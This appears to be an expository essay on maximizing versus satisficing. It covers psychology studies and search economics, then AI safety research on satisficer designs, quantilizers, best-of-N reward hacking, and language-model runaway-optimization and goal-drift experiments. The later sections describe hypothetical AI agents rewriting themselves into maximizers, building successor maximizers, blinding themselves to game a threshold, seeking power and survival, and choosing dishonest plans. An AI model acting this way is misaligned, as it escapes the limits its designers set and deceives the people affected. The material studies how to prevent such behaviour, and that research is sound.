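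Maximizers may also have cared more about pay, while some satisficers may have accepted less money for work they expected to enjoy more. That would explain both the satisficers' lower pay and their greater satisfaction without either group having made a mistake. Iyengar and colleagues can't rule this out because they measured no other quality of the jobs, such as working conditions or the chance of promotion. The salary analysis also covers only about 120 of the original 548 students, and the students rated their jobs before starting them.

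It is hard to tell what made the maximizers less satisfied. They already felt worse in November, when their search had barely begun. Even after controlling for those feelings, the researchers found that students were less satisfied with their jobs if they had often fantasized about other ones or wished they had pursued more options. Once these two factors were also controlled for, maximizing itself made no significant difference. But a student who, for some other reason, dislikes the job she has accepted will also wish she had pursued more options.

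### Wanting the best and being good at getting it

Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 2007 that people who express a stronger desire to maximize have worse life outcomes. In *Maximizers versus satisficers* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2007), the same researchers looked for an explanation in how these people make decisions. Maximizers reported doing less to cope with problems, depending more on other people when making decisions, and avoiding decisions more often.

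Economic theory defines a maximizer as someone who chooses well. The people Parker and colleagues studied only said they wanted the best, and wanting the best evidently doesn't make people good at getting it. Depending on others isn't always a weakness, though. Job-hunting students who did so more tended to get higher pay, perhaps because careers advisers know more about salaries than most students do.

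Evan Polman suggested in 2010 that maximizers get more good results and more bad ones. Cheek and Schwartz (2016), in *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, explain the idea with job applications. Sending more of them tends to bring more offers and more rejections, and bad news generally affects mood more than good news. This fits the students rather well, since outside the top-ranked universities the median maximizer planned 20 applications and the median satisficer 10. If they carried out these plans and received about the same number of offers, the typical maximizer had about ten more rejections.

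### Three things in one score

Critics of the Maximization Scale pointed out that it combines high standards, long searches and difficulty deciding in a single score. Someone who agonizes over which video to rent gets a higher score even if she would be happy with any decent film. Difficulty making decisions is also a common symptom of depression, so counting it as maximizing is likely to make maximizers appear more depressed.

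By 2016, Cheek and Schwartz had 11 published scales to compare. In 2008, Gergana Nenkov and colleagues analysed more than 5,000 people's answers to the original statements. They cut the list to six, two for each of the three components, and advised researchers to score each pair separately. The same year, Dalia Diab and colleagues argued that maximizing just means trying to find the best option. They left out difficulty deciding and wrote new statements such as "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes."

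In 2012, Brandon Turner and colleagues instead kept long searches and difficulty deciding in their measure of maximizing but dropped high standards, partly because people with high standards tended to be better off psychologically. They also measured satisficing on a separate scale, so a person could score high on both. The table shows how the results differed.

| Scale | What it measures | How high scorers differ |
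|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and colleagues | All three components in one score | Less happiness and life satisfaction, more depression and regret |
| Nenkov and colleagues | High standards | More regret, but no difference in happiness, life satisfaction or depression |
| Nenkov and colleagues | Long searches | Less life satisfaction, more regret |
| Nenkov and colleagues | Difficulty deciding | Less life satisfaction, more depression and regret |
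| Diab and colleagues | Mostly high standards | More regret, but no difference in life satisfaction |
| Turner and colleagues | Long searches | No difference in happiness or optimism |
| Turner and colleagues | Difficulty deciding | Less happiness and optimism |
| Turner and colleagues | Satisficing | More happiness and optimism |

Whether maximizers appear unhappy therefore depends on the scale used. On both scales that measure decision difficulty separately, people who find decisions difficult are less content, but people with high standards are no less content than anyone else. The results for people who search at length are inconsistent, perhaps because Nenkov and colleagues measured this tendency with only two statements, one about car radios and one about jobs.

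The result for satisficing is less impressive than it looks, because some of Turner and colleagues' statements have little to do with when a person stops searching. One is about accepting that life is often uncertain, and people who accept that may well be happier however they choose. A scale that Raffaella Misuraca and colleagues published in 2015 comes closer to Simon's meaning with the statement "In choosing between alternatives, I stop at the first that works for me."

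Cheek and Schwartz propose defining a maximizer as someone whose goal is to choose the best option and whose strategy is to seek out and compare many options. They treat regret and difficulty deciding as possible causes or effects of maximizing, not parts of it. They also distinguish wanting the best from having high standards. A house seller who insists on $22,000 may have a very high standard, but she is a satisficer if she takes the first offer that meets it.

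Someone who wants the best washing machine and buys the one that a consumer magazine ranks first has the goal but not the strategy, so she isn't a maximizer by Cheek and Schwartz's definition. This is odd because, if the magazine is reliable, an economist would say that she has optimized better than someone who spends three weekends comparing machines.

### Goals, strategies and newer evidence

Researchers have since studied the goal of getting the best separately from the strategy of searching and comparing a lot. In their review *The Adaptive Function of Maximizing Decision-Making Style*, Jia and Ma (2024) report that people who use the strategy tend to be less satisfied with their lives and to have more negative feelings. People who have the goal tend to be as satisfied with their lives as others, or more so. The two tendencies often occur in the same person, so a score that combines them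 can hide this difference. Jia and Ma predict that people with the goal but not the strategy will be the best off. They infer this from studies of each tendency on its own, because earlier researchers had not grouped people by their combination of the two.

Belli, Carrillat and colleagues (2022) assembled the largest body of evidence in *The wellbeing implications of maximizing*, which combined 683 results from 108 papers and covered 47,245 people. They took it as established that maximizers have lower well-being and asked what makes the difference larger or smaller. As they expected, the difference was smaller when people focused on the process of choosing rather than the outcome. They also expected it to be smaller for simpler choices, but only some of their measures of simplicity supported this. With a sample this large, chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, but it's still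 unclear what a high score means, because researchers disagree about how to define maximizing. In the thesis *Adaptive and Maladaptive Maximizing*, Hughes attributes part of the conflict between studies to this disagreement, noting that some researchers have linked maximizing with *higher* life satisfaction and optimism.

Culture may also matter. Shim, Shin and Lee (2024), in *Maximization strategies in relationship and career enhances life satisfaction through meaning making*, linked maximizing when choosing a partner and a job to higher life satisfaction among adults in South Korea, where families expect people to settle both by about age 30. *Maximizing tendency and meaning in life* (2025) compared Chinese and American samples. Among the Chinese participants, the goal of getting the best was more strongly connected with finding life meaningful than the maximizing strategy was, while among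 the Americans both were central.

Almost all of these studies rely on people's descriptions of themselves, but *Maximizers Abandon More Before Decisions, Regret More After Decisions, and Re-Maximize More* (2025) measured the strategy using 2022 shopping records from Taobao, China's largest online marketplace. Shoppers who maximized abandoned more decisions, regretted more of the ones they made, and returned to maximizing when they had to decide a second time. This supports the link between long searches and regret.

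### Does maximizing make people unhappy?

Schwartz and colleagues assumed that maximizing makes people unhappy, but acknowledged that unhappiness could instead lead people to maximize. People who are already unhappy will find many of their choices disappointing. If they blame the choices, they may search harder next time, be disappointed again, and search harder still.

*Choosing to be happy*, a survey of a large national sample, provides some evidence on whether maximizing comes before lower well-being. Older people reported less maximizing than younger people, and people who reported less maximizing had better well-being two years later, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences and bad events in people's lives. But a lasting trait, such as a tendency to worry, could lead a person both to maximize now and to feel worse two years later.

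Experiments are better evidence of cause. Cheek and Schwartz describe a series in which Jingjing Ma and Neal Roese put people into a maximizing frame of mind before they chose. This increased their regret and dissatisfaction, and made them more likely to return a product or switch to another. The experiments show that trying for the best can make people less satisfied with a particular choice, but not that it makes them unhappy or depressed in general, which would take much longer to test.

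Rebecca Shiner found in 2015 that maximizers were less satisfied than satisficers after a final decision but more satisfied after a reversible one, at least in the short term. If maximizers were simply gloomier people, they should have been less satisfied in both cases.

### When the best offer leaves the seller worse off

An economist would judge how well maximizers choose by subtracting the costs of searching from the value of what they find. In the earlier example, each offer costs the house seller $500, and the amounts above $10,000 average $4,000. If exactly 20 buyers are interested and old offers stay open, a seller who wants the best offer has to hear all 20. The highest will be about $24,400 on average, but hearing them all costs $10,000, so she nets about $14,400. Her neighbour, who takes the first offer of at least $15,000, sells for $19,000 on average and nets about $17,300. The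 first seller therefore ends up $2,900 worse off, even though her house sells for $5,400 more.

The first seller is maximizing the price. If she wants the most money after paying for offers, she isn't optimizing, because she keeps paying for offers that cost more than they are likely to add. Her neighbour isn't optimizing either, because his threshold is below the reservation value, but he comes much closer. If each offer costs $5 instead, she does better than he does. She nets about $24,300 by hearing all 20 offers, while he nets less than $19,000.

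Cheek and Schwartz cite a mathematical model by Francisco Álvarez and colleagues in which people divide limited time between choosing and other activities. In the model, looking at every option can be best when there are few, but satisficing becomes the better policy as the number grows.

The questionnaires don't measure any of this. Changing the radio station takes almost no effort, so someone who does it constantly may be searching the right amount. Looking for a new job takes up evenings and may or may not be worth it. Yet agreeing with a statement about either habit raises a person's score in the same way. The scale also averages answers about different parts of life. Schwartz and colleagues doubt that anyone looks for the prettiest stamp to put on a tax return. Someone who searches hard for a job and not at all for a stamp may be dividing her effort sensibly, but she could have the same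 score as someone who does the reverse.

The questionnaire would probably classify a seller as a satisficer even if she had calculated her reservation value and followed it exactly. She accepts $18,400 knowing that a higher offer would turn up eventually, so she can't honestly agree that she never settles for second best. Someone who takes the first offer out of laziness can't agree either, and the questionnaire puts them in the same group, although only the seller who follows her reservation value is optimizing.

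The study of job-hunting students also doesn't show which group stopped at the right point. If a maximizer's ten extra applications took five hours each and produced the whole pay gap, the student would have earned an extra $7,430 in the first year for 50 hours' work, and the satisficers would have stopped far too soon, at least financially. But the number of interviews and offers didn't explain the gap, so the extra applications may have earned nothing.

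The maximizers' anxiety and lower satisfaction also count against maximizing, but nobody knows how many dollars half a point on a nine-point scale is worth. Iyengar and colleagues ask whether people's results or their feelings should come first when they do better but feel worse.

Satisfaction is also an awkward measure of how well someone has chosen. Two sellers who each net $17,000 have done equally well financially, but if one compares the result with the best price she can imagine, she will rate it lower than the other does. Her dissatisfaction matters if it makes her miserable, but it isn't evidence that she stopped searching at the wrong point, because she might have felt the same wherever she stopped.

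Jia and Ma describe a gambling experiment that measures results more directly. People learned about several decks of cards by drawing from them. Those who scored high on the search strategy, a habit of looking for something better, switched decks more often and preferred decks that paid well at first but lost more overall. This is only one task, though, and switching decks costs nothing in itself.

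The questionnaires have some bearing on the process claim. If satisficers describe themselves accurately, they aren't trying to find the best option, though they might still be trying to make the best use of their time, which the scales don't measure. A questionnaire alone can't test whether satisficing can be derived from costs, but an experimenter could give people one and then have them search for offers at a known cost. If maximizers held out for more than the reservation value and satisficers settled for less, neither group would be optimizing, and their earnings would show which group's mistake lost more money.

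## Kinds of AI satisficer and whether they turn into maximizers

Programmers can specify exactly when a machine stops searching, which a questionnaire can't reveal about a person. AI researchers took up satisficing because they worried about what a very capable maximizer might do. Their stock example is a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns everything within reach into them. A machine with a goal of only nine paperclips may be safer, depending on how its programmers express that goal. People have used the word "satisficer" for at least four different designs.

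### Four designs

A *capped maximizer* gets utility from each paperclip up to the ninth and none from any after that, so it maximizes E[min(paperclips, 9)]. It still gains from being more certain that it has nine. If it is 99.9 percent sure, counting again or making a few spares might make it 99.99 percent sure, and its utility function sets no level of certainty at which it would stop. The clinic manager who maximized her chance of an on-time delivery had to charter the plane for the same reason.

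A *threshold agent* accepts any plan with an expected total of at least nine paperclips. Unlike the capped maximizer, it may accept a gamble that has a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips and otherwise produces none, because the expected total is ten. The capped maximizer counts only nine of those paperclips, so it values the gamble at almost nothing and prefers nine paperclips for certain. No utility function defined on outcomes fits the threshold agent, just as none fitted the manager who was content with a 0.90 chance.

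A *first-acceptable agent* considers plans one at a time and takes the first acceptable one, which is satisficing in Simon's narrow sense. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) gives a version for agents that learn by trial and error. The agent picks actions at random while every action's average reward is below the aspiration level. Once an action's average rises above that level, the agent keeps choosing it.

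Programmers often write agents like this without being told to. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) recounts a 2009 study in which Rosenfeld and Kraus examined 98 programs by computer science students, 41 for a shopping task and 57 for a version of Monopoly. The students' grades depended on performance and they could use as much computing power as they liked, but none coded the exact optimum. Independent judges found that about three quarters of the programs satisficed. A few shopping programs used a simple cut-off price such as 800, when the best cut-off was 789.20. These rules were nearly optimal, although neither the programs nor, apparently, the students had calculated the optimum.

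A *cost-counting agent* stops thinking when the benefit of another computation would not justify the resources it uses, as in Russell and Wefald's work. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) uses "satisfice" in roughly this sense, treating the decision to stop as one way an agent allocates limited resources.

The table shows how each design relates to maximizing and whether it would pass up a better plan that has no downside, as the seller did by turning down $17,000.

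| Design | How it reduces to maximizing | Does it take a better plan that is free? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped maximizer | Redescription and the process claim both hold by construction | Yes, unless the improvement is beyond the cap |
| Threshold agent | Redescription holds only with a function that rates whole plans | It may or may not |
| First-acceptable agent | Derivation from costs holds if its aspiration level is the reservation value | Not if it would have to keep looking |
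| Cost-counting agent | Derivation from costs holds if its estimates are right, and the process claim holds because it is trying to optimize | Yes, if it knows about the plan |

Language-model agents, which use a language model to choose their actions, don't reliably fit the last row. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested whether such agents stop searching when their own judgments of the evidence suggest that further searching is useless. They rarely did, and telling them the stopping rule or the cost of searching was not enough. Given a budget of 8 or 16 actions and a source that kept failing, they based their stopping on the deadline instead of the evidence.

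### Armstrong's argument

The best-known objection to AI satisficers concerns the threshold agent. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines one that values paperclips equally and has a target of nine. It is content once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. The argument that it may nevertheless become a maximizer has five steps:

1. The agent accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches the threshold.
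2. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well as the satisficer, because it always takes the action with the highest expected utility and the satisficer sometimes doesn't.
3. If the satisficer has a plan that reaches the threshold, then turning itself into a maximizer and leaving the job to that maximizer also reaches it.
4. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be easier than carrying out a complicated plan itself.
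5. Nothing in the satisficing rule counts against doing so.

Armstrong concludes that we should assume satisficers are "as likely to be as dangerous as maximisers" unless programmers manage to ban every variant of this trick.

Armstrong mentions an exception to the second step, in which other agents might punish the satisficer for becoming a maximizer. One commenter on the post suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands because trying to take over the world would provoke opposition. The step also depends on the rewrite working. An agent that isn't sure it can copy its utility function correctly might expect fewer paperclips from its successor than from its own plan.

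The fourth step is the most doubtful. If a box of paperclips is in the next room, fetching it is easier than designing a maximizer. Rewriting itself becomes attractive to an agent only when the task is hard and the rewrite is easy, which depends on the agent and on what its programmers have made available.

Preventing the agent from editing its own code would not solve the problem. Other commenters pointed out that it could build a separate maximizer to do the work, and that this maximizer might keep going after the satisficer's goal was met.

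### What the rule permits and what the agent wants

The title of Armstrong's post says that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, but the argument mostly shows that their rule permits them to. An agent wants one plan more than another if it ranks that plan higher. A threshold agent ranks all acceptable plans equally, so it has no more reason to become a maximizer than to fetch the box of paperclips. How easy a plan is matters only if the programmers also told the agent to prefer easy plans.

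In 2015 Armstrong similarly wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, or it could first turn itself into a maximizer, write an enormous piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, or send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese. All of these plans meet the threshold. We expect a satisficer to do the minimum required, but the rule doesn't include this requirement, so programmers have to define the minimum and add it.

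Even with the same threshold, what a first-acceptable agent does depends on where its plans come from. If it considers plans an office worker would suggest, it will probably buy some paperclips long before it considers rewriting itself. If it searches through all short computer programs, it might come across a maximizer early on.

Sometimes, though, a threshold agent has to change itself to meet its target. A commenter called BruceyB gave the example of Sally the Satisficer, who needs an expected nine paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that after winning she would accept the nine, so she expects only ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5. If she first turns herself into a maximizer, she will refuse the nine and get ten, so she expects ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which meets her target.

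Sally's problem is that she applies her threshold again after the coin toss. If she could choose a complete strategy beforehand and stick to it, she could decide to refuse the nine without changing anything else about herself. She would then act like a maximizer on the show, since only the best strategy reaches nine. But if several strategies met the target, she could still choose any of them. Armstrong accepted the example and added it to the post.

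Another possible fix is to require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold at all times. But as a reply to the post points out, the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off as soon as it reached the threshold, since it would then never receive bad news that lowered its expectation.

The capped maximizer is already a maximizer, but it doesn't necessarily have reason to become an *uncapped* one. An uncapped maximizer would give up nine certain paperclips for the 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> gamble, so a capped maximizer that expected such gambles would be unwise to hand control to it.

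### Setting an upper limit

A threshold agent can become a maximizer because it sets no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. One commenter therefore proposed a utility of 1 if the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11, and 0 otherwise. This agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximizer, because a maximizer would overshoot the range. Someone replied that this agent is just another utility maximizer, and the two sides soon agreed that they were arguing about words. The upper limit is useful under either description, because it rules out the plan that Armstrong was worried about.

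Armstrong returned to the problem in 2017 with agents whose expected utility is bounded above and below. Such an agent has a reason to reject any successor that would overshoot. But it could still build a machine that maximizes the probability of having exactly ten paperclips. That machine would produce about the right number, then might go on counting and guarding them forever. An upper limit on paperclips rules out making too many, but it doesn't limit anything else the agent might do.

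Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have developed this idea into *aspiration-based agents*. The agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) try to keep the expected total of one or more quantities inside a set of acceptable values. In the simplest case, the set is a single number.

Suppose such an agent has to bring home four apples on average. A market sells packs of three, and the agent can buy one pack or two. If it walks, it is sure to get there, so it can achieve any average from three to six. It can average four by buying one pack with probability 2/3 and two packs with probability 1/3. If it takes a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3, it can achieve any average from two to four, so it would have to buy two packs whenever it arrived in time. In longer tasks, the agent works out the achievable range for each action, chooses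 actions that keep the target within reach, and adjusts the target after each step.

Both journeys meet the target, so the designers can choose between them on other grounds. They might prefer walking because its result varies less, or prefer whichever plan changes the world less. Heitzig and colleagues use such criteria to try to deal with the undefined behaviour that Armstrong complained about. The agent's safety then depends heavily on those criteria.

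The designers can prove that the agent will hit its target on average, as long as the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct. But an agent can hit a target on average by producing extreme outcomes. Heitzig and colleagues give the example of an agent told to restore the Earth's average temperature to its pre-industrial level, which could meet that target in expectation by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. They designed their method to choose intermediate actions instead. Their method requires programmers to write the decision procedure by hand, so the proof doesn't cover a language model that learned its behaviour in training.

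Having several targets helps too, because an agent that pursues one to excess is likely to miss another. Two thresholds can't always be combined into one when outcomes are uncertain. A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that they can, by looking only at whichever quantity has the smaller surplus. But suppose an agent needs an average of nine paperclips and nine staples, and a coin toss will give it either 20 paperclips and no staples or the reverse. Both averages are ten, so it meets both thresholds. But it always ends up nine short of one item, so it fails the combined test. Aspiration-based agents avoid this problem because they never combine their targets into a single score.

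Later work in this line has returned to a single objective. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an agent that chooses actions at random, with better actions more likely. It gives each action a negative value Q and chooses it with probability proportional to (−Q)<sup>−β</sup>. If β is 3, an action worth −1 is eight times as likely as one worth −2. The agent would become a maximizer if β were infinite, so its designers keep β finite to avoid the risks of over-optimization.

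### Why most goals can still favour power

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that a threshold agent can tend to seek power even when it chooses at random among acceptable outcomes. They use "power" to mean roughly the ability to reach many different outcomes, and an agent that has been switched off can reach almost none.

Their satisficer has a finite menu of options and picks uniformly at random from those whose expected utility is at least t. Let A and B be two groups of options on the menu. The theorem assumes that B contains n copies of A. This means there are n ways of swapping outcomes that each turn A into part of B and leave the other copies and the menu as a whole unchanged.

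Reassigning any utility function's values to the outcomes in every possible way produces a set of functions. Turner and Tadepalli proved that at least n times as many of these functions make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A as make it more likely to choose from A than from B. Functions that make the two equally likely are left out of both counts.

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. He survives in two outcomes and dies in one, so n is 2. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. Turner and Tadepalli work through a threshold of 3, and the other rows below follow from the same rule.

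| Threshold | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely | Average chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (every outcome is acceptable) | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 7 (only the best outcome is acceptable) | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 of 6 | 2/3 |

The last column doesn't change, because averaging over all six assignments treats the three outcomes alike. An agent that ignored its goal and picked an outcome at random would also survive two thirds of the time. So the tendency to survive comes from there being more ways to survive than to die, not from satisficing, and lowering the threshold doesn't remove it.

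The theorem depends on the agent choosing among *outcomes*. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. The driver has to keep the car on the road whichever city they pick.

The theorem also doesn't cover a first-acceptable agent that considers options in a fixed order. For such an agent, the order can matter more than the number of options. Suppose Pac-Man has a threshold of 3 and always considers the ghost first. He accepts death whenever it is worth 5 or 10, as it is in four of the six cases. If he considers the cherry first, he survives in at least four of the six.

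"Most goals" also means most ways of reassigning the values of a given utility function, counting each equally. Programmers don't choose goals that way, and may be much more likely to choose some than others. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that we will build AI systems that seek power over the world, and may not be worrying if an AI shares human interests or can't be redirected from one kind of outcome to another.

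### Can language models hold a target?

These arguments assume an agent that follows its rule exactly. Language models learn their behaviour from data, so a model told to keep something at a target may not do so. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) treats keeping to a target as maximizing the negative of the expected distance from it. On that description, a model that goes far above the target is maximizing the wrong thing.

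*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. In the simplest task, the model had to keep one level near a target. At each step it chose how much to consume, which raised the level, and then a random change lowered the level by one unit on average. The model earned a point for each unit it consumed, but when the level was more than ten units above or below the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of difference between the level and the target. Each model played ten games of 100 steps and could see the full history of its actions and rewards.

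Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to maintain. With two independent levels, both models sometimes drove one far above its target while the other stayed close. In one game, GPT-4o mini kept both levels within about ten units of their targets for 41 steps. One then began to climb and finished 227 units above its target. In another game, the same model consumed more and more, and one level ended 10,978 units above a target of 100.

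*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, adds that some games went well to the end, but models usually didn't recover once they had gone wrong. The researchers examined individual games because failures began at different times and affected different levels, so averages would have hidden them. The paper reports no overall failure rates, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

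The models weren't maximizing their total reward, although they resembled runaway maximizers. Near the end of the worst game, GPT-4o mini consumed 325 units in one step, which earned it 325 points and a penalty of almost 110,000 under the scoring rule. Perhaps it pursued the points for consumption and ignored the penalty, which it received as a separate number. Its prompt also included an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards", so it was not simply told to hold a target.

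The model may instead have been copying its own earlier choices. In much of that game, its consumption rose by exactly five each time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and so on. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list self-imitation as one possible explanation, along with a tendency to fall back on maximizing when uncertain. The task makes these explanations hard to tell apart because the model could raise a level but never lower it. Any habit of consuming more than one unit per step would eventually push the level far above its target, whether or not the model was trying to maximize anything. Letting models lower the level too would make the test better.

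In a fourth task, which had no target, the models divided ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one game, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures. Both models date from 2024, and much more capable ones have appeared since, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

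Other experiments also found models departing from their instructions, though not always by maximizing. *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift in language-model agents, gave agents one goal, such as making profits or reducing emissions, then pressured them to pursue the other. All of them drifted to some extent, and they drifted further after spending longer on intermediate steps. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found that most models don't fully use their abilities when pursuing an assigned goal. Such a model may fall short of the best result even when told to maximize.

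Several agents with limited goals can also cause a problem together. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents each tried to maintain their own electricity supply, drawing on a shared reserve that regrew over time. Nobody told them to preserve the reserve, although each would need it later. They took too much from it and undermined their own supplies.

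## Whether satisficing limits optimization pressure in AI

If satisficing is just optimization under another name, an AI built to satisfice may be no safer than one built to maximize. The argument for this is short:

1. Satisficing is optimal once we count the costs of search and deliberation.
2. AI satisficers satisfice in that sense.
3. So AI satisficers press on their objective as hard as an optimizer would.

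Armstrong worried that a satisficer might build a maximizer or turn itself into one. This argument doesn't depend on either possibility, because it treats the satisficer as an optimizer already.

Testing the argument requires a measure of *optimization pressure*, which is how far selection by a score moves the chosen options away from the *base distribution*. The base distribution is the spread of options that an ordinary, unselective process would produce.

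### Why pressure matters

Suppose the house seller asks an AI agent to plan her sale. The agent scores each plan by how much money it expects her to net, and the base distribution consists of the plans that ordinary estate agents would suggest. The score leaves out honesty. If the agent picked an ordinary plan at random, it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking one that involves painting over a damp wall to hide the damp from buyers. But hiding the damp raises the price, so dishonest plans are more common among high-scoring plans. An agent that searched millions of plans for the highest score would be much more likely to choose a dishonest one.

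Something similar happens with language models. In *best-of-N sampling*, a model writes N responses to a prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) tested this on school maths problems. As N grew, the chosen answers were right more often at first and then less often, while their scores stayed high. A reward model can be accurate on typical answers and still overrate a few unusual ones, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of those will be generated and chosen. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N can deteriorate in this way when N is large.

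More optimization pressure isn't always harmful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out four possibilities. As pressure increases, the real quality of a model's responses may keep rising, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

### A limit on how common a harm can become

Consider a first-acceptable agent that draws plans independently from the base distribution and takes the first one whose score reaches its threshold. Let p be the share of ordinary plans that are acceptable, and let D(a) be the probability of drawing one particular acceptable plan, a. The agent might draw a straight away, or reject one plan and then draw a, or reject two, and so on. Its chance of choosing a is therefore

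D(a) + (1 − p)D(a) + (1 − p)<sup>2</sup>D(a) + … = D(a)/p

The agent never chooses an unacceptable plan, and it chooses each acceptable plan 1/p times as often as the base distribution would, where p is the probability that a plan drawn from that distribution is acceptable. If one ordinary plan in eight is acceptable, a harm can be at most eight times as common among the agent's choices as among ordinary plans. So if 0.1 percent of ordinary plans hide the damp, at most 0.8 percent of the agent's choices will.

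The share reaches 0.8 percent only if every dishonest plan is acceptable. If dishonest plans were no more likely than others to meet the threshold, it would stay at 0.1 percent. The programmers don't have to know which is true, or even to have thought of dishonesty, because the same limit applies to every kind of harm.

The shift can also be measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits. That is 3 bits when p is 1/8, and each halving of p adds one bit.

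On average, the agent examines 1/p plans before it stops. An agent that took the best of exactly eight plans would have the same limit of eight, because it can only choose a plan it has drawn, and it is at most eight times as likely to draw any given plan in eight draws as in one. In both cases, pressure is limited because the agent looks at few plans, whether or not it is willing to settle for less than the best. If computing power becomes cheaper, someone using best-of-N can raise N, and the limit with it, while a first-acceptable agent with a fixed threshold stops at the same point however many plans it could examine.

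Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a related result for systems in which a fallible checker accepts or rejects a model's answers. Suppose 30 percent of the answers are right, and the checker accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Then 27 percent of all answers are right and accepted, and 14 percent are wrong and accepted, so about 66 percent of accepted answers are right. That figure is the same whether the model can write ten answers or ten million. If the system instead submits the answer with the highest score, its accuracy when it has many answers to choose from depends on whether right or wrong ones get the very highest scores. Iyengar treats this as a question researchers have to answer case by case.

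### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design with the same kind of limit. A *quantilizer* ranks the plans in the base distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the design, describes it as a formalization of satisficing. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent, so it makes no plan more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

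If no two plans have the same score, a first-acceptable agent whose threshold admits the top 10 percent of plans chooses each plan with the same probability as a 0.1-quantilizer. But programmers fix the threshold score for the first-acceptable agent and the fraction of top plans for the quantilizer, so the two behave differently on a much harder task. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a million reaches the threshold. The first-acceptable agent keeps drawing until it finds one, which can make a plan up to a million times as likely as it would be in an ordinary draw. The quantilizer still draws from the top 10 percent, so it usually gets a lower score but makes no plan more than ten times as likely.

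Quantilizing also makes an agent less likely to hand its task to a maximizer. If one ordinary plan in a million involves building a maximizer, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most once in 100,000 decisions. A first-acceptable agent that draws from the base distribution is similarly unlikely to choose such a plan, as long as p isn't tiny.

A quantilizer limits how much more often it can choose any plan than its base distribution would. Taylor proved that no other rule with the same limit achieves a higher expected score. A quantilizer is therefore a kind of optimizer, because it maximizes expected score subject to that limit, but calling it one doesn't weaken the limit.

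*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a related guarantee about the average hidden cost. If the score leaves out costs that average $10 across ordinary plans, they average at most $100 across a 0.1-quantilizer's choices. But this assumes that the score leaves out only costs. Suppose half of all ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of $1,000 and the other half have a hidden cost of $1,000. The average is zero, yet a 0.5-quantilizer could choose only from the costly half. Carey shows that if hidden benefits can be arbitrarily large, a quantilizer has no performance guarantee, while imitating the base distribution still has one.

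Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, the score rewarded a walking robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring human demonstrations. They beat the maximizer on the designer's real goal in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the walking task, and only when they copied the top 1 percent of demonstrations; in the other two, they did somewhat worse. The experiments support the idea that reducing optimization pressure reduces gaming of the score, but they give little reason to prefer mild pressure to none.

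*Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly objects that quantilizers that draw from a language model are more dangerous than the model to the extent that they are more powerful, and that they have to generate many responses to use one. But the danger doesn't have to grow as fast as the power. A 0.1-quantilizer makes a harm ten times as common only if every plan with that harm scores in the top 10 percent.

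### When cheaper computing raises the threshold

The limit of 1/p depends on the threshold, so it matters whether the threshold comes from costs. Suppose the scores of ordinary plans have the same distribution as the offers in the earlier example, averaging $4,000 above a minimum of $10,000. If the agent uses the reservation value as its threshold, p is 0.25c, where c is the cost of drawing and scoring one plan, in thousands of dollars.

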